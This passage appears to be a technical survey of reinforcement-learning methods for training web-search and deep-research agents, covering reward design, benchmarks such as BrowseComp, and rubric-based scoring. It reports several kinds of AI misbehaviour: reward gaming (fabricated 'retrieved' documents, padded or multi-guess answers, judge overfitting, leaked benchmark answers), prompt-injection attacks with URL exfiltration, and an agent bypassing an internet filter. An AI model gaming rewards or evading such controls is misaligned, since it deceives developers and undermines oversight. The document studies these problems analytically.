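Without the format reward, GRPO scored about a point higher than PPO in three of the four comparisons at 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the fourth, with the 7-billion-parameter base model, it scored 8.1 points lower, and adding the format reward removed most of that gap. The format reward also raised the smallest base model's score by 7 to 9 points. A base model often gets the tags wrong at first, and it cannot search without correct tags. The paper concludes that the format reward helps consistently, but scores fell with it in four of the 12 settings. Each setting has one score, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

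The formula for the GRPO advantage suggests why a format reward might need careful tuning. Suppose all four attempts at a question give wrong answers, but two have the right format. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The group now contributes to training, but the difference in format has as much weight as the difference between right and wrong answers had in the earlier example. Jin and colleagues, using PPO, found that too large a value of $\lambda$ makes the model concentrate on format and answer less well.

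Jin and colleagues also tried a small bonus of 0.1 for wrong answers when the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. Trajectory C would probably qualify, since a page on Dick's life is likely to mention Chicago. The bonus made almost no difference in one setting and lowered the score by 1 to 5 points in the other three. They concluded that a reward for the final answer already encourages good queries.

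Results are mixed on whether base or instruction-tuned models are the better starting point. In Search-R1, the instruction-tuned models began with higher rewards and learned faster, but the base models caught up during training and scored higher on the tests at 7 and 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues, however, got better results from instruction-tuned models in most comparisons. In the follow-up study, models already specialized in reasoning did worse than general ones, which suggests that they were worse at following the search instructions early in training.

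The search engine also affected what the model learned. When Jin and colleagues replaced the search results with random text, the agent learned not to search. With a weaker, word-matching engine it searched often but inefficiently, and with a stronger one it trained more steadily. In the original Search-R1 experiments, retrieving three passages per search gave an average score of 43.1%, compared with 37.5% for one and 40.0% for five. One passage often misses the answer, while five include more irrelevant text, which may discourage the model from relying on search results.

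### Partial credit in R1-Searcher and ReSearch

Two other systems from March 2025 gave partial credit for answers, using the token-level F1 that Buck and colleagues had used in 2017. Under F1, trajectory D would earn 2/3 instead of 0. The group's rewards would be 1, 0, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages would be about +0.8 for A and B, −1.6 for C and 0 for D. Training would no longer discourage D's good searches, but it would still reinforce B's careless one.

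In ReSearch, Chen and colleagues use the answer's F1 score as the reward when it is above 0. If it is 0, the model gets 0.1 for following the format and nothing otherwise. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 19,938 MuSiQue questions. In a test of transfer to HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model matched the reference answer exactly on 43.5% of questions, compared with 34.4% for the best prompted method.

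Chen and colleagues also noticed their models correcting themselves. One question asks who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The model searched for his name and got pages about a different Martín Ramírez. It wrote that it had made a mistake and searched again with more detail. It then stated that his party was Mexico's Labor Party, searched for the Mexican election and named the correct winner. Nobody had explicitly trained it to notice a bad search. However, the second set of results, which the paper abridges, mentions the Labor Party but not Ramírez Pech. The model may have guessed his party, which would have earned the same reward.

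*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits training into two stages. The first uses 350 questions and gives the model 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the right format, whether or not its answer is correct. The second uses 8,148 questions, drops the search reward, and scores the answer by F1, minus 2 points for any format mistake. A Llama model trained without the first stage stopped searching altogether and answered from memory. An outcome reward can lead a model to search only if some of its early attempts include a useful search.

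Song and colleagues made the format rules stricter each time the model learned to get around them. The model sometimes wrote its own "retrieved" documents without searching, so the final rules forbid this. One model trained without a KL penalty began to produce nonsense late in training.

They compared three answer rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Exact match and cover match both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but cover match counts any answer that contains the reference answer as right. The table gives the percentage of test answers that contained the reference answer.

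| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for questions like these. The results only partly support this, since exact match did nearly as well as the other rewards on HotpotQA but collapsed on the other two datasets. Search-R1, which also trained with exact match, did not collapse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The two projects used different training questions and algorithms, and Search-R1 gave wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −1, so the cause is unclear. With cover match, the model learned to write long answers full of extra information that happened to include the right one.

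R1-Searcher also compares reinforcement learning with imitation. Song and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to reproduce 4,768 good trajectories from another model. It averaged 50.1%, compared with 60.6% for reinforcement learning. Asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, the imitating model assumed from memory that the king was George III and searched only for the date of his death. The search confirmed the date, and the model took this as proof that he was the last Hanoverian king. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king and found William IV, then searched for the date of his death.

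Song and colleagues used Reinforce++, a descendant of REINFORCE that trains without a critic. It did better than GRPO, which also has no critic, on the kinds of questions it had trained on. GRPO searched more often and did better on Bamboogle. Their average scores were almost the same, at 58.9% and 59.0%.

### Judge models for short answers

F1 and exact match both compare words, so they can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Chen and colleagues measured this problem by also asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On HotpotQA, their trained 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 43.5% under exact match and 63.6% under the judge, while a single search scored 31.9% and 49.6%. The trained model's lead grew slightly, from 11.6 to 14.0 points, but the judge accepted about 20% of its answers that exact match had rejected.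 An exact-match reward might wrongly penalize a similar share of attempts during training.

Chen and colleagues used the judge only for testing, but Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) used one as the reward in *MASKSEARCH*, a system from Alibaba. They trained a model to fill in names, dates and other facts that a program had removed from Wikipedia passages, searching for them where necessary. These exercises need no human-written questions and are almost unlimited in supply. Format and answer each made up half of the reward, and the researchers tested three ways to score the answer.

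- **Token recall** is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text, since extra words cost nothing.
- **Token recall with a length penalty** subtracts up to 0.8 for long answers. With a one-word reference, however, answers of up to eight words lose nothing and a 16-word answer loses only 0.2. The model learned to list several possible answers within the limit. "Chicago, Berkeley or Des Moines" would earn full marks.
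- **A judge model**, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the answer with the reference and gives 0 or 1.

In the final comparison, the model trained with the judge reward scored 34.7 and 19.5 higher than the other two. The same judge scored that comparison, which favors the model trained on its judgments. Still, the recall-trained model clearly failed by padding its answers. Wu and colleagues report that the judge reward solved this problem and kept training stable.

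A judge of this kind is a learned reward, which both DeepSeek and Jin and colleagues had avoided. Its task is much narrower than that of WebGPT's reward model, which had to predict which of two long answers people would prefer. Persuasive wording is less likely to mislead a judge that only checks whether "Chicago, Illinois" means the same as "Chicago", though a policy could still find wordings that the judge wrongly accepts. The judge would correct the reward for trajectory D but would not change the reward for B, because a lucky guess of "Chicago" is still a correct answer.

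### How the 2025 scores compare with 2026 results

Researchers were still training agents with Search-R1's method in 2026, partly to study its weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks evidence for many training questions. If the test questions have similar gaps, some of the 43.1% average from 2025 comes from the model's memory, and some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix by searching that copy.

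The scores are not directly comparable with the 2026 measurements of commercial agents. Search-R1's figures come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which read three short passages at a time from a fixed encyclopedia and gave answers of a few words. The 2026 evaluations of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tested whether the pages those systems cited supported the claims in long reports. Comparisons within a single 2025 experiment, such as training with and without search, are more likely to remain valid than the absolute scores, which were already rising with model size.

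The difficulty of the training questions also limited what these agents learned. Song and colleagues sorted questions by how many attempts a prompted model needed to get a right answer. When they replaced the questions that took more than 20 attempts with easier ones, the trained agent searched less often, and its average score fell from 60.8% to 58.8%. Harder questions make an agent search more, but they also make successes rarer. If an agent has a 5% chance of answering a question, its chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and 56% in the 16 attempts per question that Song and colleagues used. R1-Searcher moved from Wikipedia to live Google results at test time without further training and did better there on Bamboogle, but training on the live web raised new problems of cost and control.

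## Hard questions, live web access and the commercial research agents

For an outcome reward to teach an agent to search, the question must require searching and a program must be able to check the answer. But a model can answer many questions in the older datasets from memory or with a single search. With GRPO, an agent learns only from questions that it answers correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, so developers needed harder questions as agents improved during 2025.

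A question such as "Why did the Hanseatic League decline?" takes a lot of reading to answer, but no simple program can mark the answer. Developers therefore looked for questions that take many searches to solve but have answers that are easy to check, such as a name, a date or a number. The answer should also have many plausible alternatives, so that guessing rarely succeeds. "Chicago" is a weak choice because a model that knows only that an author was American could guess it fairly often.

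### Building a question backwards

The usual method starts from the answer. Applied to the *Blade Runner* question, it has three steps:

1. Take a fact from a known page, here that Philip K. Dick was born in Chicago. A single search answers the question "In which city was Philip K. Dick born?"
2. Replace his name with a description from another page, "the author of the novel behind the film *Blade Runner*".
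3. Replace the film's title in the same way, with "a 1982 film that took its title from an unrelated novel about smuggled medical supplies".

The reference answer is still "Chicago", so the marking program does not change. But the question no longer contains a name to type into a search engine, so an agent has to identify the other novel, the film and the author before it can look up the birthplace.

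Researchers at Alibaba automated this for WebDancer, a search agent they published in May 2025. A language model picks a name in an easy question, searches for information about it, and rewrites the question with a description in place of the name. Each repetition adds a step without changing the answer.

Each description has to fit only one thing. If step 3 produced "a 1982 science fiction film", an agent might settle on *The Thing*, which adapts a story by John W. Campbell, and answer Newark, where Campbell was born. It would get no reward despite sound research, and training would discourage its searches. Confirming that the intended answer fits takes a few lookups, but showing that no other answer fits is much harder.

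Another method combines several clues about one thing. Steel's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard for a test of this kind, quotes a question about a soccer match played between 1990 and 1994. The match had a Brazilian referee, two yellow cards for each team, and four substitutions, one of them for an early injury. The answer is Ireland against Romania, and one match report is enough to confirm it. Finding the match takes much more work because each clue alone fits too many matches. If there are 100,000 candidates and each of five independent clues fits one in ten, all five together leave about one candidate. An agent that starts from any one clue has 10,000 candidates to go through, while someone who already has the answer only has to check five facts.

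*SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) describes automatically generated training questions that were harder than those in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and difficult even for OpenAI's research agent.

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, filtered existing datasets instead. They first removed questions whose answers change over time or depend on opinion. Then they had the untrained model answer each remaining question ten times without searching, and dropped the question if any response contained the right answer. This left 80,000 questions, three-quarters of them from multi-step datasets.

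The filter removes most, but not all, questions that the model can answer from memory. If the model guesses the right answer 5% of the time, the question still has a 60% chance of passing. Zheng and colleagues used 16 attempts per question in training, so such a question would often produce a lucky guess like trajectory B's.

### BrowseComp

In April 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that has become the standard test of this kind of search. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), human trainers wrote each question by starting with a fact and building a question around it, usually by combining several characteristics, each shared by many things. The answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change.

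The trainers then confirmed that GPT-4o, with and without browsing, the reasoning model o1 and an early version of OpenAI's research agent all failed the question. They also ran five different Google searches to check that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

The trainers kept only questions that certain models had failed, which partly explains those models' low first scores. GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% correctly, and o1 without browsing answered 9.9%. A later model that wasn't used in the selection has a small advantage over them.

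OpenAI compares BrowseComp with programming competitions, which test an important part of a programmer's work but not all of it. BrowseComp's questions never require long answers or weighing conflicting sources. The full set is also expensive to run. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) introduces a 120-question version for university laboratories, with half the questions for developing an agent and half for validating it.

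### What developers disclose about their training

OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, in February 2025, two months before BrowseComp. The agent searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it is a version of the company's o3 model trained with "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1.

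According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company created new browsing datasets to train the agent. Some tasks had known answers, and others were open-ended and came with rubrics. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric, so Deep Research was not trained on outcome rewards alone. OpenAI did not name the algorithm or give the number of tasks, the balance between the two kinds, or whether the agent trained on the live web or on stored pages.

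Some Chinese developers disclosed more. Moonshot AI described its agent, Kimi-Researcher, in June 2025. The company trained it with REINFORCE and gave one reward for a correct final answer and a penalty for faults such as invalid tool calls. If a correct attempt has $T$ steps, step $i$ receives

$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where $r$ is the reward for the whole attempt. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first step of a 10-step success gets 0.63 of the reward and the first step of a 20-step success gets 0.38, so shorter successes count for more. Search-R1's reward had no such term, and its model could make an unnecessary search for McComb's location at no cost. Moonshot also discarded some failed attempts during training, because pushing down the probability of everything in them can make the policy collapse.

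Alibaba's researchers first trained WebDancer to imitate successful trajectories and then used DAPO, an algorithm that builds on GRPO. Most of the reward depended on a judge model's marking of the final answer, and a small part depended on format. In September 2025 the same laboratory released Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent with open weights. Its developers rewarded only correct answers, since the model had already learned the format by that stage.

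MiroMind (2026) announced the latest version of its agent MiroThinker in March 2026 and described four stages of training. The first two teach the model to plan and use tools, partly by imitation. The third is direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of its attempts without a separate reward model. MiroMind ranks the attempts in each pair only by whether the answer is correct, and says that enforcing fixed output patterns would introduce biases. The last stage is GRPO in live environments, with an extra KL penalty on unlikely tokens in failed attempts, apparently to deal with the instability that Moonshot had run into.

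MiroThinker's results depend on checking at answer time as well as on training. One verifier checks the agent's individual steps, another checks the whole chain of evidence, and the system can send the agent back to try again. In a press release, MiroMind reports that the step verifier raised accuracy by 26.4 points on a hard subset of BrowseComp and cut the number of steps by about 82%. Although these are the company's own figures, they suggest that selecting and checking attempts at answer time still adds a lot, as best-of-64 did for WebGPT.

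The largest American developers now publish scores but very little about rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, credits the model's abilities to years of research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not describe the browsing tasks or how OpenAI scored them. Outsiders can study the effect of a reward for correct answers in Search-R1 or Tongyi DeepResearch, but they cannot tell how much of a commercial model's skill comes from such a reward.

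### From 1.9% to 91.5%

The table gives BrowseComp scores in percent. Steel collected the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude Mythos 5 figure comes from R&D World (2026), and the last one comes from OpenAI's launch page.

| System | Published | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | April 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI deep research | April 2025 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 54.9 |
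| Tongyi DeepResearch | September 2025 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | June 2026 | 88.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5 |

OpenAI's page also lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 is about nine questions, so the test no longer separates the best systems well.

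Later systems have also overtaken the launch score of OpenAI's research agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. The agent scored a record 26.6% in February 2025, when o1 scored 9.1%. Kimi-Researcher scored 26.9% in June 2025, up from 8.6% before reinforcement learning. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0%. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that need browsing and other tools, OpenAI's agent scored 67.4% at launch, against a previous best of 63.6%.

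Developers report most BrowseComp scores themselves, and the setup around the model can matter as much as the model. When an agent's accumulated text exceeds the model's limit, a program has to discard or condense some of it. The open model GLM-4.7 scored 52.0% in its standard setup and 67.5% with a method for managing its context. Running several agents on each question raised Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3%. Parallel, which sells a search service, limited GPT-5.4 to 25 tool calls and got scores between 40% and 53%, depending on the search service. OpenAI reports 82.7% for the same model.

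### How much of the score is search

An agent can also score well on BrowseComp by recalling answers from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents answered up to 44.5% of the questions without any tools. When they had tools, more than half of their queries came from the model's own hypotheses rather than the search results, so the agents were often looking for pages to confirm an answer they had already guessed.

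The researchers then kept the search tool but removed the pages that supported the right answers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* gives results for two models. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with the depleted search tool, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The scores had depended on finding confirmation. The Decoder's interpretation is that searching pulls agents away from correct answers. A more charitable interpretation is that the agents gave up guesses they could not support, as a careful researcher would, although the test marks this wrong.

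This habit suits the questions, because when an answer is hard to find and easy to check, guessing a candidate and checking it is often the quickest approach. An outcome reward on similar questions would strengthen the habit. It fails on facts that the model never saw in pretraining. *LiveBrowseComp* collects 335 questions, drawn from sources such as film databases and earthquake catalogs, that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written. Every agent scored below 2% without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicted its rank on LiveBrowseComp.

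Answers can also leak onto the web, where an agent may come across them. OpenAI found the answers to GAIA widely available online and blocked several sites before it tested its research agent. Anthropic revised the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For the single agent, it marked three more solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It blocked the leaks and reran 11 flagged questions with the multi-agent version, which still solved eight. The effect on these scores was small. In training, however, an outcome reward is the same whether the agent copied the answer from a leaked list or found it through thirty searches, so developers who train on the live web also have to block such pages.

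An agent rewarded for one short answer also gets no practice in finding every relevant item. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tests agents on this in large document collections, with tasks such as finding all the legal cases on a point. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%. Agents built with OpenAI's Codex software rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had looked at less than half of the collection.

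### Where the agent practices

Developers also have to choose the environment an agent trains in. Search-R1 used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which is cheap, returns the same results for the same query every time, and has no request limit beyond the speed of the developer's own machines. But a fixed copy can lack documents the agent needs. Zhao and colleagues found such documents missing for more than a third of their training questions, and an agent can't find them however well it searches.

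#### Search from a model's memory

A language model trained on much of the web can also act as the search engine. ZeroSearch (2025) fine-tuned one model to return documents in response to another model's queries. In *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes the query, writes the search results and continues reasoning from them, all in one pass. Song and colleagues had added a rule to R1-Searcher to stop their model from inventing documents this way, but SSRL trains the model to do it. The reward depends on the format and the final answer, and training incurs no search fees.

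To estimate how much a model could find in its own memory, Fan and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. If $C_i$ of $K$ attempts at question $i$ are correct, the chance that a random $k$ of them include a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{K-C_i}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 87.2% of Bamboogle by this measure, about two and a half times its single-attempt score. On BrowseComp, this model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model passed o1's score of about 10% given enough attempts.

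These scores are upper limits that a user would not see in practice, because someone has to pick out the right attempt, and Fan and colleagues found that majority voting did not do this reliably. The measure also counts answers that are right by luck. An answer that a model gives once in a thousand tries will appear at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning can bring out some of this hidden knowledge because training uses the reference answer to select the right attempts.

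Fan and colleagues report that SSRL models did better across various benchmarks than models trained with Search-R1 or ZeroSearch. The SSRL models could also use a real search engine afterwards without further training, which they describe as preliminary evidence of transfer. Most of their benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, which the models had certainly read, so the results are little evidence of how the models handle facts they have never seen. In their tests of untrained models, searching over several turns or stopping to reflect gave worse results than sampling more attempts with the same number of tokens. An agent on the real web needs to search over several turns, and training with a simulated search engine may not teach it to, because the simulated results contain only what the model already knows.

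#### The live web

Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the live web. A search returns the title, URL and snippet of ten pages. To read a page, the agent passes its URL to a separate reading agent, which goes through the text one segment at a time, notes what is relevant, and stops when the page looks unproductive. The reward is −1 for a format mistake and otherwise the F1 score of the final answer. As in Search-R1, the training loss excludes text that the tools return.

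Most of the difficulty was in the engineering. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 attempts each, and each attempt could make up to ten tool calls, for a maximum of 40,960 calls per step. Providers limit how often a customer can call them. At 200 requests a second, the example Zheng and colleagues give, the requests alone would take more than three minutes in a step that used every call. After 34 steps, when it could have made almost 1.4 million calls, the agent was still learning to search more on the hardest questions. Zheng and colleagues spread the work over 50 servers.

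They also had to deal with noise, because some websites block automated visitors by sending back irrelevant text or nothing at all. If this happened when trajectory A opened the page on Dick's life, A might fail, and training would discourage its good queries because of a connection fault. The system therefore retries failed requests. It also stores search results for about a week and reuses them when the agent repeats a query, which saves money and ensures that attempts at the same question get the same results for the same query.

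The next table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, accepted. The Search-R1 agent started from a base model and searched its usual copy of Wikipedia, while the other two agents searched the web.

| Test set | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.0 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
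| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

DeepResearcher has the highest score on every set, but the comparison does not establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that training on the real web is a fundamental requirement for capable research agents. The three agents differ in their training questions and algorithms as well as their environments, and the test included no agent trained the same way as DeepResearcher but on a fixed index. DeepResearcher's lead over Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA is under two points on samples of 512 questions, which chance could explain. Search-R1 scores higher on both sets by F1, the measure that DeepResearcher trained on.

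The clearest gain is on Bamboogle, whose answers are not all in Wikipedia. DeepResearcher beat R1-Searcher there by 7.2 points, or nine questions out of 125. But Zheng and colleagues say R1-Searcher restricted each of its queries to Wikipedia, so some of the gap may come from the pages it could reach rather than its training. R1-Searcher also improved on Bamboogle when Song and colleagues moved it from a fixed index to live results, so at least some of its skill carries over to live search.

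The case for live training is stronger for reading pages than for writing queries. An agent that has only read short, clean passages has never had to choose among ten links or give up on a bad page. Live training seems to add a few points on short factual questions. It may help more on BrowseComp questions, which can lead an agent through dozens of sites, but a direct comparison would need two copies of one model that differ only in their training environment.

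### The risks of an open connection

Searching the live web, unlike searching a fixed index, exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page that the agent may follow instead of the user's. An attacker could use this to change an answer or make the agent reveal private information. OpenAI tested its research agent with several such attacks. Before it added protections, text-only attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4.0% of the time, and attacks that included images succeeded up to 18.5% of the time. With the protections, the rates were at most 0.5% and 2.6%. The test attacks were simple, and OpenAI expected some real ones to be more advanced.

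Part of the protection came from training on examples of such attacks. Another part restricts what the agent can do, and works even if an attack succeeds. The agent is not allowed to make up a web address, because an address can carry information out, such as a user's password added to the end.

WebGPT had a similar limit, since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues nevertheless warned in 2021 that a capable enough system might get around such limits, and argued that developers should face a growing burden of proof that web access is safe, even during training. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed a filter on its internet access during a training run.

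## Rubrics for long reports and credit for single search steps

An outcome reward needs a reference answer, but a question such as why the Hanseatic League declined has none, because two good reports could emphasize different causes. Training on short answers does not prepare an agent to write such reports either. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on four sets of questions that need long answers. The agent averaged 14.9 out of 100, while a newer model of similar size, with no training in search, averaged 36.5 when given retrieved passages.

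Usually, a judge model marks the report against a rubric for that question. OpenAI had used rubrics for some of deep research's training tasks but published few details. DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that first appeared in November 2025, has public data and code, so outsiders can follow its training signal step by step.

### How a rubric scores a report

For a question $x$ and a report $y$, the rubric consists of criteria $r_k$ with weights $w_k$, and the score is

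$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $J$ is the judge's mark, which is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. A weight can be negative, so a criterion can also describe a fault. Suppose the rubric for the Hanseatic question has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the growing power of territorial states | 3 | 1 | 3 |
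| Explains Dutch competition in the Baltic trade | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distinguishes causes of the decline from its symptoms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The points add up to 4 and the positive weights to 6, so the report scores 0.67. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Shao and colleagues expect this to make the scores more consistent and less dependent on the judge's biases.

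### Rubrics that change during training

The rubric has to come from somewhere, and a model that writes criteria from the question alone may miss important evidence or include mistakes. For most of its training questions, DR Tulu's rubrics therefore start with a search:

1. Before training, a program searches the web with the question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout training.
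2. At each training step, the agent researches the question several times and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads these reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and proposes new ones. Positive criteria cover strengths or facts that the agent has found and the rubric lacks. Negative criteria describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.
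4. After the judge has marked the reports, a program deletes the changing criteria on which every report got the same mark. It ranks the rest by how widely the marks vary and keeps only the top ones, up to a fixed number.

Deleting the uniform criteria loses no training signal, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. But ranking criteria by how much their marks vary may keep some because they are vague and the judge marks them erratically.

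Small additional rewards cover format, search tool use and citations. Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without the citation reward and got similar results, which suggests that the rubrics produced most of the improvement.

### DR Tulu's results

The agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate about 16,000 trajectories that GPT-5 generated. It then trained with GRPO on roughly 9,000 questions, all requiring long answers. ScholarQA in the table is a test of scientific literature reviews, and scores are out of 100.

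| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
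| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

DR Tulu scores 15.6 points higher on average than Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent trained on short answers. Two-thirds of this lead comes from ScholarQA, where Tongyi gets zero for citations because it gives none. On the other three tests, DR Tulu's lead averages 6.8 points.

DR Tulu and OpenAI's agent have similar average scores, but OpenAI's is ahead on every test except ScholarQA, though two of its scores come from samples of only 100 questions. DR Tulu's clearest advantage is its cost, which Shao and colleagues put at about $0.002 per ScholarQA question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's agent.

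Imitating GPT-5 raised the average by 22.0 points, and reinforcement learning with the rubrics added 11.7, about a third of the total improvement. Shao and colleagues also compared three kinds of fixed rubric by training an earlier version of the agent, which averaged 54.7, for 500 steps with each. The average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 56.7 with rubrics written from search results. In all three runs the agent improved mainly on ScholarQA, and with the general rubric it got worse on the other tests. In a longer comparison, letting the rubrics change added up to 2 points.

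The method does not need a judge much stronger than the agent. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B itself to write and apply the rubrics, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did so. They also found that a higher reward in training did not always mean a higher score on the tests, a common sign that an agent is overfitting to its judge.

### Rubrics learned from expert preferences

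GPT-4.1 chooses DR Tulu's criteria, which may not match what people value in a report. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. They created more than 5,000 research questions and had language models write several reports on each. People and a checking model then removed the weaker reports, leaving the best two for each question. Choosing between two good reports is harder, but it gives more information about fine differences in quality.

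Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared the pairs of reports. At least three judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. WebGPT's reward model was trained on such preferences to score answers directly. Lv and colleagues instead used these preferences to train a rubric generator with GRPO. The generator writes a weighted list of criteria for a question, and a judge model scores both reports against it. The generator's reward is +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher, and −1 otherwise.

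Suppose the experts preferred report P to report Q, and the generator proposes two criteria. P gets 0.8 for explaining Dutch competition and 0.5 for readability, while Q gets 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 3 and 1, P scores 0.73 and Q scores 0.60, so the generator's reward is +1. With the weights reversed, P scores 0.58 and Q scores 0.80, so the reward is −1. Over many pairs, the generator learns which qualities the experts cared about for which questions. Two further rewards depend on the format of the list and another model's rating of its quality.

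After this training, the generator can write rubrics for new questions without further human work. Lv and colleagues report that its rubrics identified the reports experts preferred more reliably than general rubrics or rubrics from an untrained model. Agents trained with these rubrics also improved on DeepResearch Bench.

The method still requires a lot of computing power because a judge model has to grade every report. Lv and colleagues used 32 processors to train their agents and another 192 to run the judge, which has 235 billion parameters.

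The generator's reward depends only on which report the rubric scores higher. A rubric that ranks the pair correctly by a small margin, or only because the preferred report is longer, earns the same +1 as one that captures the real reason for the preference. Bias in the experts' choices can therefore pass into the rubrics, as labelers' slight preference for longer answers passed into reward models trained on WebGPT's comparisons.

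### Finding the evidence before writing the question

DR Tulu and Lv and colleagues both start with a question and then work out what a good report should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* describes the opposite order, which resembles the way developers build short questions backwards from their answers. For the Hanseatic League, it would work like this:

1. A program picks the League as a topic, turns it into a broad question and retrieves documents about it.
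2. A language model splits the question into narrower ones, such as how Dutch shipping competed with the League's. The program keeps a narrower question only if it finds documents that help answer it.
3. The program repeats this to a depth of three levels. The result is a tree of about 55 questions, each with its evidence.
4. The model works back up from the ends of the branches. It combines the most important points into one research question and turns them into criteria, seven on average.
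5. A second model, GPT-5.1, checks that the documents support the criteria and that the question actually asks for what the criteria reward. It revised more than 90% of the pairs and dropped 7.9%.

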